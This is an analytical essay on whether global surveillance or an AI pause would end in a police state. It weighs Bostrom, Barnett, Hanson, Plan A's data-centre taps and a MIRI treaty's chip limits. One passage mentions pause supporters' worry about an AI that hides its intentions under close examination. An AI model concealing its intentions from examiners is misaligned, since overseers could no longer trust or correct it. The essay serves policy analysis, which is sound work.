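The system flags roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter it finds, so a flagged person has only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When a test looks for something very rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true cases.

Bostrom gives no detection rates, but he suggests that governments without a universal monitoring system might lock up anyone whom unreliable indicators give a greater than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. A 1% chance means 99 innocent people for each plotter, almost the hundred to one that he expects a frightened public to accept. The imaginary system above falls well short of that standard. To meet it, the system would have to flag only about 0.01% of innocent people, or one in 10,000.

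Bostrom's defenders reasonably reply that a flag in the high-tech panopticon can lead to a conversation with an officer instead of prison. Eight million conversations a year come to about 22,000 a day, which a world police force could easily handle. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from getting the necessary equipment and materials. If a second check cleared 99.9% of the innocent people flagged and kept 99% of the plotters under suspicion, about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters would remain, or roughly one for one.

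This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both may flag a vaccine researcher who handles a dangerous virus for good reasons and clear a terrorist in the same job. The second check would also let another 79 plotters go, bringing the number at large to about 160. If one successful plot is enough to end civilization, the second check would make arrests fairer but the world less safe. Stricter screening would catch more plotters but also lead to more wrongful arrests, so moving the threshold can't solve the problem.

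A system that wrongly flags 0.1% of people each day, instead of each year, makes eight million mistakes daily. If these fall at random, about three in ten people will get at least one visit or call within a year. A continuous monitor judges everyone thousands of times a day, so achieving even the yearly rate in the table would require extraordinary accuracy in each judgment.

Nobody could be sure how accurate a total surveillance system was before relying on it. Developers would have few if any real attacks of the relevant kind to test it on, so they would have to use staged ones, and a real plotter might behave differently. Brewer notes that people can easily fool image-recognition systems and that attackers would have every reason to learn how. A system that seemed to work could also discourage governments from preparing for the attacks it missed.

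Evidence from real surveillance programmes is limited, but a review of one American programme found little benefit. From 2006 the US National Security Agency collected telephone records in bulk under court orders. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anybody said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, received classified briefings and examined cases in which officials said the records had helped. Its January 2014 report identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and none in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the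 FBI might have found him anyway.

The programme fell far short of total surveillance, since analysts started with a phone number they already suspected and followed its contacts outwards rather than scanning the whole population for suspicious behaviour. Better data might have revealed more plots, and there may have been few to find. Even so, the review gives reason to doubt that a government with records about everyone will notice the people it doesn't already suspect. Later in 2014 the same board took a much more favourable view of a programme directed at particular foreigners abroad.

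### When the state is the danger

Brewer considers a best case in which good people run an extremely effective worldwide surveillance system that the world has agreed to democratically. Even then, Brewer argues, people would think less freely and behave more alike, because new and unpopular ideas usually develop in private. Trust would also be worth less if nobody had to earn it. Bostrom sees a possible gain instead, because a society with very little crime could punish people less harshly and might find it easier to cooperate. Neither offers evidence about trust, and the harms Brewer describes are bearable compared with billions of deaths.

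The case for total surveillance is even weaker without these assumptions. If some countries refuse to take part, an attacker can work from one of them. If the wrong people run the system, they can use it to stay in power. And anyone who wants to do enormous harm and has no other way to do it has a reason to seek a job in the surveillance administration.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* takes this last worry much further. It compares only catastrophes and does not count the loss of freedom, which makes its argument harder to dismiss as a preference for liberty over survival. The essay points out that states were responsible for the man-made events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of their own people, and the communist governments of China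 and the Soviet Union probably killed more than 100 million people between them.

A world state responsible for preventing every misuse of technology could never risk losing power. Its rulers would therefore treat dissent as a threat to survival, and one critic thinks at least 15% of the population might strongly resist them. Killing that many people would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation even without a black-ball technology.

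The author also expects such a state to increase technological danger. Its rulers would seek powerful weapons to stay well ahead of everyone they governed. Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case somebody broke the rules. The panopticon would need an AI that watched through everyone's camera and could summon armed police, which the author considers a grave danger in itself. The rulers would also have reason to suppress any invention that might shift the balance of power, including some that would protect people. An unchanging society is easier to control than a growing one, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

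In a footnote, he considers the risk of mass killing by rulers. Mass killing usually hurts rulers today because it provokes revolts and damages the economy, and he grants that automated police and robot workers could remove those restraints. But he thinks the same technology would often remove the motive too. Rulers with an unbeatable police force would not need to kill dissenters, and an automated economy could keep everyone comfortable with a small share of its output. This argument offers some reassurance about massacres, but not about permanent tyranny. In another footnote, he accepts that better policing or stronger global governance might, in theory, make civilization more vulnerable.

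Readers of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that it misrepresents Bostrom, who never says that a small chance of a black ball would require watching everyone on earth. In the comments, its author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" and agreed that Bostrom's case for surveillance is only *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. But the author did not withdraw the main claim, that a panopticon would be a bad choice even for someone who cared only about existential risk. Another reader suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for a limited period of danger. The author replied that this would help only if there were a reliable way to take the powers back.

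Both sides could state their disagreement as an inequality. Surveillance reduces the total risk only if:

chance of devastation from Type-1 attacks × share of that risk removed > added chance of a catastrophe caused by the surveillance

Suppose the chance of devastation from Type-1 attacks over the next century is 10%. If the number of attackers needed is log-uniformly distributed, a system that stopped 99% of attackers would remove about 51% of that risk, or about 5 percentage points. Anybody who thinks a world surveillance state would add more than a one-in-twenty chance of mass murder or permanent tyranny should then reject it, provided those outcomes are as bad as the devastation. If the chance of devastation is only 1%, the limit falls to about one in 200. The risk from the state doesn't shrink in the same way, because the state would exist whether or not a black ball ever appeared.

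Neither Bostrom nor his critic puts numbers into such a comparison. The historical cases don't supply numbers either, since no government has ever ruled the world and the critic chose examples because they were terrible. But the cases make it hard to assume that the right-hand side is small, especially for a state with no rivals and no foreign country its victims could escape to.

Another argument is that surveillance would turn some people against the society that imposed it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic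 residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Expanded policing could then start a vicious circle in which monitoring makes new enemies, who seem to justify more monitoring. He recommends working against totalitarian movements and trying to bring radicalized people back.

Ćirković's evidence that surveillance radicalizes people is a plot summary and general scholarship on totalitarianism, not data on how many people it has radicalized. The effect would also have to be very large to defeat a system that worked well. If the police stopped 99% of 8,000 plotters, 80 would get through, and if the system doubled the number of plotters, 160 would. Surveillance would have to multiply the number of plotters by 100 before 8,000 got through. The objection is much more serious for a mediocre system, because one that stopped only half of all plotters would achieve nothing if it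 doubled their number. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and allows that an unlucky world might need something like the panopticon.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković's other proposal is to identify black-ball technologies before anyone invents them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as mostly random and then looks for ways to police the results. A car owner whose engine fails goes to a mechanic with a mental map of how its parts fit together, rather than despairing at the thousands of parts or demanding constant monitoring of each one. Ćirković wants researchers to build a similar map of technology, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game that shows which inventions lead to which others. Governments could then steer development away from the dangerous branches.

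Such a map would be most useful for the next few steps from what engineers already understand, but nobody needs a complete map to see that cheaper uranium enrichment would make bombs easier to build. Distant consequences are much harder to predict. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of quantum mechanics, which would count as a black ball if nuclear war killed billions, though no one would have guessed that at the time. Ćirković accepts that the task is enormous, but he replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. However, the methods he cites come from planning in fields such as mining, cloud computing and aerospace, where forecasters can mostly name the technologies they are comparing.

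A more troubling reply draws on Bostrom's warning that risk assessment can itself create danger by producing information that helps attackers. An assessment good enough to help a government avoid a recipe for ruin might also lead a terrorist to it. Keeping the assessment secret would bring back all the problems of secrecy in the "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom adds that assessment lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. A government that knew which research to stop would still have to stop it everywhere, and the most dangerous users might be the least willing to obey. The critic's example is a ban on laser enrichment, which companies such as GE and Hitachi would respect but North Korea probably would not.

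### Defence instead of prevention

A society that can't stop every attack might still survive the ones that get through. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* lists cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and genetic improvements to the immune system among the options against an engineered pathogen. These defences avoid the base-rate problem because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker. Most would also help against natural epidemics, and none gives a government power over its critics.

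Defensive measures might also be a better use of the money. Bostrom estimates that his panopticon would cost $140 per person per year, which would buy everyone in the world 280 protective masks a year at 50 cents each. He also recommends promoting air filtration, outbreak monitoring and public health capacity, and differs from his critics mainly in doubting that defence will always be enough.

The critic goes further and argues for faster progress in all research. If a defence would normally arrive ten years after the weapon, doubling the pace of research would shorten the gap to five years. The weapon would also arrive sooner, but the critic assumes that the defence will come eventually and that the danger lies in the gap. One reader answered that discovering a defence isn't the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach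 billions of people. The critic responded by defining an antidote as something cheap enough to do the job, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. That fixes the logic, but the argument now depends on claims about prices and delivery times instead of a general faith in antidotes, and the essay has no evidence for those claims.

Nielsen notes that violence has fallen over the last four centuries even as technology has given individuals more power, and he credits institutions and social norms. Markets also help make societies safer when customers can see the danger. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. After three of them crashed within a year, its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia,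 which sometimes leaked and killed people, with chemicals called CFCs, which were safer for the household but damaged the ozone layer. The damage took decades to understand, and stopping it required an international treaty.

He wants institutions that supply this second kind of safety more reliably, but doesn't claim they could handle everything. Some recipes for ruin might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technology exists. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would be one, though he considers it implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that spread like a plague. He sees little protection against dominant recipes except preventing the research that leads to them. He also expects very advanced AI to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, which would leave less time to build defences.

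This is the main reply to the defensive strategy, and it is partly a matter of definition. If masks and vaccines would limit the damage, there is no Type-1 vulnerability. Supporters of the strategy are therefore arguing that Type-1 vulnerabilities will be rare or short-lived, and a person can accept that and still wonder what to do about the exceptions.

Partial defence would make even the exceptions easier to police, because civilization could survive more missed attacks. Suppose a pathogen could kill a billion people per release and the authorities missed 80 attacks out of 8,000. Probably nobody would survive. If filters, masks and vaccines limited each release to 10 million deaths, the same 80 attacks would kill at most 800 million people. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it is below Bostrom's 15% threshold.

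People disagree about whether defenders can achieve such reductions, especially in biology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss "defensive acceleration", the strategy of investing heavily in technologies that favour the defender, which is associated with the programmer Vitalik Buterin. They are pessimistic because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against, and they expect openly released AI models to help people make them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, so their pessimism about defence supports its position. They propose that countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects, mainly by controlling specialised chips, but they don't conclude that governments should watch everyone.

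## The case that an AI pause ends in a police state

People who predict that an AI pause would end in a police state may be making any of three claims:

- A pause would need mass surveillance at once.
- A pause would need mass surveillance eventually, when ordinary people can afford to train dangerous models.
- A pause would make a totalitarian government more likely, whether or not enforcement strictly requires one.

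Each claim needs its own evidence. If inspectors could enforce a pause this year by visiting data centres, the pause would not immediately require mass surveillance. But that would not show what enforcement will require in thirty years, or what a later government might do with the inspectors' powers.

Matthew Barnett makes the fullest case, which concerns later decades, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He argues that keeping advanced AI from being built for long enough would probably take a worldwide police state. (A different Barnett wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher.) He is quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief pause and leaves that question to others. He defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He defines advanced AI as AI that can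 do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10% and 50%.

Barnett cites prominent people who had asked for something similar. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and the philosopher Toby Ord wants humanity to go through a "long reflection" before starting ambitious and irreversible technological projects.

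### Why a temporary pause might not end

Some of the past moratoriums Barnett lists ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Others lasted, such as the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. He doubts that governments will ever lift their bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes unless the bans become impossible to enforce.

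He describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law from the start, as many did with cloning. They could extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became a plan to close every plant. Or regulators could tighten the rules until hardly anyone could meet them. He sees American nuclear power as an example, because new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

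Barnett thinks an AI pause would naturally be extended. Many supporters of a pause want developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. Their main worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, and Barnett doubts that anyone could rule that out within decades. Ending the pause would also get harder with time. If chips kept improving during the pause, developers could use all the accumulated computing power as soon as it ended, and AI might advance very suddenly. Governments that saw this coming would hesitate to end the pause, and the delay would make the eventual jump larger. People who wanted to protect their jobs or disliked change might also support extending it.

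Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that decision-makers might keep delaying for psychological reasons. Like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, they might think "not today" every time the agreed date came. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An authority capable of holding a worldwide pause together might therefore never end it.

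Barnett's cases don't show how often temporary pauses become permanent, because he picked them as illustrations and they point both ways. One reader objected that a short pause would end when AI capabilities spread to the most permissive countries and other governments felt they had to compete. Barnett replied that he had said an extension was plausible, not that it was very likely.

### Why countries would defect

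Domestic politics may keep extending a pause while foreign competition undermines it. Barnett compares this competition to tax havens. Governments have a strong common interest in taxing capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the rest. Tax havens have survived repeated international attempts to eliminate them because they profit from keeping their rates low.

He thinks the temptation to defect from an AI pause would be much greater. AI that could replace human labour would in effect give a country a vast new workforce, and within a decade that country might be richer than the rest of the world combined. He expects somebody to build such AI unless there is a strong system of global coordination, and probably a world government. Creating that government might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

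The comparison to tax havens leaves out two differences. A country can become a tax haven by passing a law, but training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, which other countries may be able to withhold. A government might also believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, including its own leaders, which nobody believes about low taxes. Such a government would have little reason to want the wealth from AI. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest if governments disagree about the danger, or if the hardware has become too common to withhold.

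### What falling costs do to a ban

Barnett expects the hardware to become that common. He used these estimates in 2023:

- It should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP.
- That much computation cost about $1 million.
- The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945.
- Better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months.

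Barnett bases the 10^24 FLOP on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does. He doesn't show the calculation, but Carlsmith's central figure is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 in total. Around 30 chips that each do 10^15 operations per second could do that much computing in a year, and an inspector looking for large data centres would not notice them.

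Suppose an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1000%, which is Barnett's example. Prices would then be eleven times as high as before, and it takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5, halvings to undo an elevenfold rise. At two to three years per halving, hardware progress alone would do it in 7 to 10 years. If algorithms kept improving as well, the two rates would add up:

years = log₂ 11 ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*a*)

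Here *h* is the halving time for hardware prices and *a* is the halving time for the compute that a given result requires, both in years. With *h* between 2 and 3 and *a* at 0.75, the answer is about two years.

The same method gives the time until an individual could afford to train such a model. The ban would raise the cost from $1 million to $11 million, which would have to halve about 13.4 times to reach $1,000.

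| What keeps improving during the ban | Time to undo an elevenfold price rise | Time for the cost to fall from $11 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 7 to 10 years | 27 to 40 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.6 years | 10 years |
| Both | about 2 years | 7 to 8 years |

These times depend heavily on the inputs, and the most doubtful input is the 10^24. It is Barnett's guess, based on the brain, at what may eventually be possible, and nobody knew how to do it in 2023. Developers used a hundred times as much compute for their largest training runs in 2025, and the resulting models still fell short of doing nearly all intellectual work. If human-level AI first took 10^26 FLOP, and that requirement halved every nine months, it would take another five years to fall to 10^24. But Barnett argues that the requirement could eventually fall below 10^24, because evolution did not design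 the brain to be cheap to produce in a modern economy.

The nine-month figure comes from work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on computer vision, and Barnett notes that it is very uncertain. Progress in recognising images may also be a poor guide to progress in general intelligence.

A ban would probably change the rates too. One reader pointed out that computing has become cheaper so quickly because selling it is very profitable, and that a ban that raised prices tenfold would remove much of the incentive to improve it. If the halving time for hardware doubled to between four and six years, hardware improvements alone would take 14 to 21 years to undo the elevenfold rise. This objection weakens the bottom two rows of the table much less, because better algorithms would cancel the rise in under three years even if hardware prices never fell again.

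### Why the ban would have to reach research

A regulator who controlled every chip factory would therefore still have to stop people from finding better methods. Barnett thinks enforcement becomes most intrusive here, because algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as experiments in AI laboratories and ideas that researchers post online. Developing an idea doesn't require a large facility, and anyone can use it once it is published. He argues that to halt this progress, a government would need to monitor researchers worldwide and police "what is ordinarily considered free speech". In 2000, Max More made much the same complaint about Joy's plan for relinquishment.

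Some supporters of strict limits agree that research is part of the problem. Bostrom reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban that covers research into improved AI algorithms. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts and proposes policy for advanced AI, also wants to limit algorithmic progress. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) argues for this because nobody can erase a discovery from people's memories, and it is hard to keep one from leaking to secret projects.

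Even if research matters, a government could slow it without a police state, because slowing a field takes much less enforcement than stopping it. Researchers build on one another's published work and test their ideas on computers owned by companies or universities, so a government could disrupt both through publishers and employers. It would need to watch homes only to stop the remaining private experiments, which matter most when one person with a cheap computer can build a dangerous model.

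Barnett thinks the world will eventually reach that stage. He adds that once somebody has trained a human-level AI, other people could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. Human intelligence can run on 12 watts, as it does in the brain. Such easy copying makes punishment after the fact a weak remedy. Someone who trained a forbidden model to make money would have to sell its work, which would help the police find them, but by then the model might be on thousands of other machines.

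To illustrate what enforcement might look like, he quotes Bostrom's description of the "freedom tag". He concludes that a global police state is "plausibly the only way" to keep an indefinite pause going for more than a few decades. He admits that this is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He doesn't accuse pause supporters of wanting such a state.

He would consider a police state the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to justify a police state, and he pointed to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as evidence that AI could learn to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. He also feared that a totalitarian culture would outlast the pause, just as East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification.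 The German example shows that a regime can shape political habits for a long time, but voting for a socialist party in a free election is very different from totalitarianism.

### Regulation that spreads as AI gets cheaper

Other critics have used the same reasoning about costs without predicting universal surveillance. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for the same debate as Barnett's contribution, Nora Belrose expected a pause to become harder to enforce as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. She noted that most proposals at the time did not restrict hardware research. Graphics chips had doubled in performance per dollar every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would become 16 times faster in ten years and 256 times faster in twenty, even without better software.

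Belrose thinks governments probably can't establish a worldwide pause. She believes that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She refers readers to Barnett for the details.

Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, estimates a much faster rate. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has, by his estimate, fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. That decline would offset an elevenfold price rise in about a year at the central rate and a little over two years at the slowest. He argues that to keep the same control over AI of a given power, regulation would have to "expand in scope quite fast, and without obvious limit". Regulators might start with specialised chips and data centres, but they would soon have to cover other hardware.

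Hanson's figure measures the cost of using AI, while Barnett's concerns the cost of training it, so the two aren't directly comparable. Hanson's figure also comes from years when companies were free to train better models. A pause that stopped them would remove one reason answers keep getting cheaper, though it wouldn't make existing models more expensive to run.

Hanson also expects expansion for a reason that doesn't depend on costs. No clear line separates AI from other software, so a rule against systems that powerfully help people do things could cover most programs. Regulators also tend to widen their remit even when technology and public opinion stay the same. He thinks an AI regulator might end up overseeing most of the world's software and hardware.

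A regulator could try to avoid this by controlling only the most powerful systems at any given time and relaxing the rules for weaker ones. Hanson thinks this would fail if the rules held back the leading developers. The most powerful permitted systems would stop improving while costs kept falling, so more and more people would be able to build systems that powerful. He concludes that AI regulation would soon have to bind many countries and would in effect need a world government. He says countries have so far mainly given global regulators the power to scold and nudge.

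This prediction is about how far an agency's authority would extend, and that authority alone would not make a police state. An agency can have authority over all computers without watching what their owners do, just as a licensing office has authority over all cars. Hanson's argument supports Barnett's only if broad authority would be useless without observation, which is most likely when the forbidden act takes place on an ordinary home computer.

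### Plan A and the claim about surveillance from the start

In July 2026 critics argued that the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would create the means of surveillance much sooner. The plan describes a verified deal between the United States and China that, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objected that its planners worried about companies gaining too much power but gave far too little thought to governments doing the same.

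The AI Futures Project quotes Krier's criticism at length in its response. He writes that past horrors were mostly "enabled by the machinery of the state rather than through commerce". Plan A includes network taps on data centres and the power to shut down 90% of training compute, and he thinks a government could use both for repression. He describes the verification system as "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

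The group replied that the American government already has these powers. It can see what happens in data centres if it wants to, take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, and block a model's release through export controls. The group argued that the taps would spread power more widely, because the public and foreign governments could see what the American government can see now. One reader answered that a government uses up a lot of political capital when it exercises the existing powers, and that it might lose in court.

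*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that the taps would give governments physical access to readable text going in and out of AI models. Plan A's writers expect nearly the whole economy to run on AI, so a government with such access could follow almost everything people did. The paper compares this to giving the state "physical access to every file on your computer".

Plan A does provide some privacy through "zero data retention", under which AI companies don't store what users send them. The critic considers the protection thin, because of the limits that the plan sets on how much computing power may run under each privacy rule, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip:

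| Privacy rule | Worldwide limit, in H100 equivalents | Share of the total if every limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | about 0.0001% |
| A weaker, probabilistic form of zero data retention | 100 million | about 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | about 99.9% |

The fully private allowance is one chip for every 80,000 people. People could not escape monitoring by running advanced AI on their own machines, because Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models. The critic also notes that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the agreement but nothing comparable to make them keep the promise of privacy. A government could drop the privacy rules and leave the rest in place.

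This objection applies even if hardware never gets cheaper, because the taps would be in place from the start. The group defends the taps as a way to make developers more transparent, but that doesn't fully answer a complaint about users' privacy.

In the discussion under the critique, one of Plan A's authors argued that surveillance would be worse under almost every alternative the group had considered, because those alternatives would leave fewer companies and countries in control of the leading models. The author added that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with much more computing under zero data retention. If that is right, governments could leave mass surveillance out of Plan A and still slow AI down. The critic's worry would then be whether they would choose to do so.

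Another participant asked what would be new, since the American government can in theory already monitor conversations with any model that runs in a large data centre. A third replied that the government now has to demand particular records from a company and give a reason, whereas under Plan A it would have direct access to the hardware. The company can refuse the demand or challenge it in court, so removing that step would increase state power even if the government saw no new kinds of data.

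### A totalitarian shift as one risk among many

Bostrom makes the most cautious version of the claim. His 2026 paper lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction". He gives no probability for this and doesn't say a pause would need such an apparatus.

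He expects the risk to depend on the kind of pause. If the leading developer paused on its own and used some of its lead for safety work, nobody would need to create an enforcement system, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A pause imposed by one government would be more dangerous and might last longer than it should. He thinks enforcing an internationally agreed prohibition might eventually lead towards "some sort of global totalitarian system". But if enforcement were loose, AI development would continue in the least cooperative countries and in secret programmes.

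He and Barnett reach different conclusions about what happens if a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware. He describes the result as ungovernable, while Barnett expects that governments determined to keep the pause would have to watch everyone by then. Both outcomes are bad, but only Barnett's is a police state. Which one happens would depend on how much surveillance governments were willing and able to carry out.

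The 2026 paper is consistent with what Bostrom wrote about surveillance in 2019, when he also warned of turnkey totalitarianism and left open whether the benefits would justify the risk. His new analysis considers only the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die of age or illness during a long delay. On that basis he mostly favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and pausing briefly just before its full release. He mentions that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such a pause could end long before hardware became cheap enough for Barnett's argument to apply.

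### Whether states would give up the pause first

Even if a long pause could survive only under a police state, governments might let the pause fail. A reader of Barnett's essay replied that "people and states will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism". The reader found it very hard to imagine Western countries accepting the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes, and thought a pause would raise the chance of global totalitarianism only slightly. The reader also expected most of the benefit of working towards a pause to come from measures that never became indefinite.

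Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not unusual. About 26% of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were among the most influential states of the last century, and governments have grown greatly over the last two hundred years. He also said the reply was compatible with his essay. In his view, an indefinite pause is either infeasible or feasible only with terrible consequences, and in either case he thinks people should be less keen to campaign for one.

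That is a fair defence of his advice, but it weakens the prediction. If governments gave up, there would be no police state, and the pause would have delayed AI development by some years. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on how people used it.

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would impose an indefinite pause. Suppose, for illustration, that governments in that position would choose mass surveillance over ending the pause one time in ten. The chance of reaching a police state this way would then be between 1% and 5%, or lower if some indefinite pauses ended before hardware became cheap. That is much less than "ends in a police state" suggests, but it is a serious risk if the result would be worldwide and permanent.

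The one-in-ten estimate could be far too low if governments face the choice in stages. They might first register specialised chips, then license smaller computers, then require software that reports certain kinds of program. At each stage, the next measure could look like a smaller step than abandoning a policy they had defended for years. But the pressure to abandon it would also grow, since each new measure would annoy more people and any country that broke away could expect to profit.

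Another reader of Barnett's essay imagined how a long pause might last without surrender or a police state. If people were still around in 2230 and AI had hardly changed since 2030, this reader would first guess that strong norms against building advanced AI had combined with treaties and monitoring of the relevant hardware and its supply chains. People would also have had to get better at telling dangerous computing from harmless computing. The reader added that they would be very surprised to learn that anyone could do this without watching everybody all the time.

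## The case that AI limits need only industrial regulation

Defenders of limits on AI think governments could hold it back without watching everybody, because AI depends on chips whose supply chain runs through a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate production of the fast memory the chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that such a narrow supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they note that China is building its own.

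Large users of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses a lot of land and power. The same authors think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. As long as dangerous AI requires many thousands of chips, a regulator could focus on a few companies.

Two detailed proposals build on this. One, by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop AI progress, possibly for decades. The other, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would slow it down.

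### A treaty to halt AI progress

MIRI's researchers wrote out the text of a treaty, with notes on the precedents for each article. At first the United States and China would run it through a council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The central rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
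| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it first, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Illegal without a special exemption |

The general ban starts at less than a hundredth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

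To enforce these rules, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of locations and serial numbers. The government would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Private owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its installation, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

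Declared data centres would be under continuous inspection. The draft treaty suggests resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and possibly a way to disable chips remotely. It compares this with American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident inspectors. A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a "challenge inspection". Once the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

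The 16-chip limit is based on how long training would take. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with unregistered chips could therefore train a small model fairly easily, but training an illegal one would take a very long time.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest a stricter limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. At the same efficiency, eight chips would take two weeks to complete the smaller run and four years to complete the larger. They concede that people would lose something if owning more were illegal, but note that nine of the chips cost at least $270,000. They think the risk of everyone dying if the limit is too high outweighs the delay to a few people's interesting projects if it is too low. MIRI's draft treaty also allows the limit to be cut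 to eight.

Under the treaty, most people would notice little change in how they use their own computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would not give a household that much computing capacity. Existing chatbots could stay in service, and people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, because the paper says it isn't feasible to stop them. They would notice that more capable general-purpose models stopped appearing. Machine-learning researchers would notice far more, because the treaty also restricts their work.

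### Plan A's rules for a slowdown

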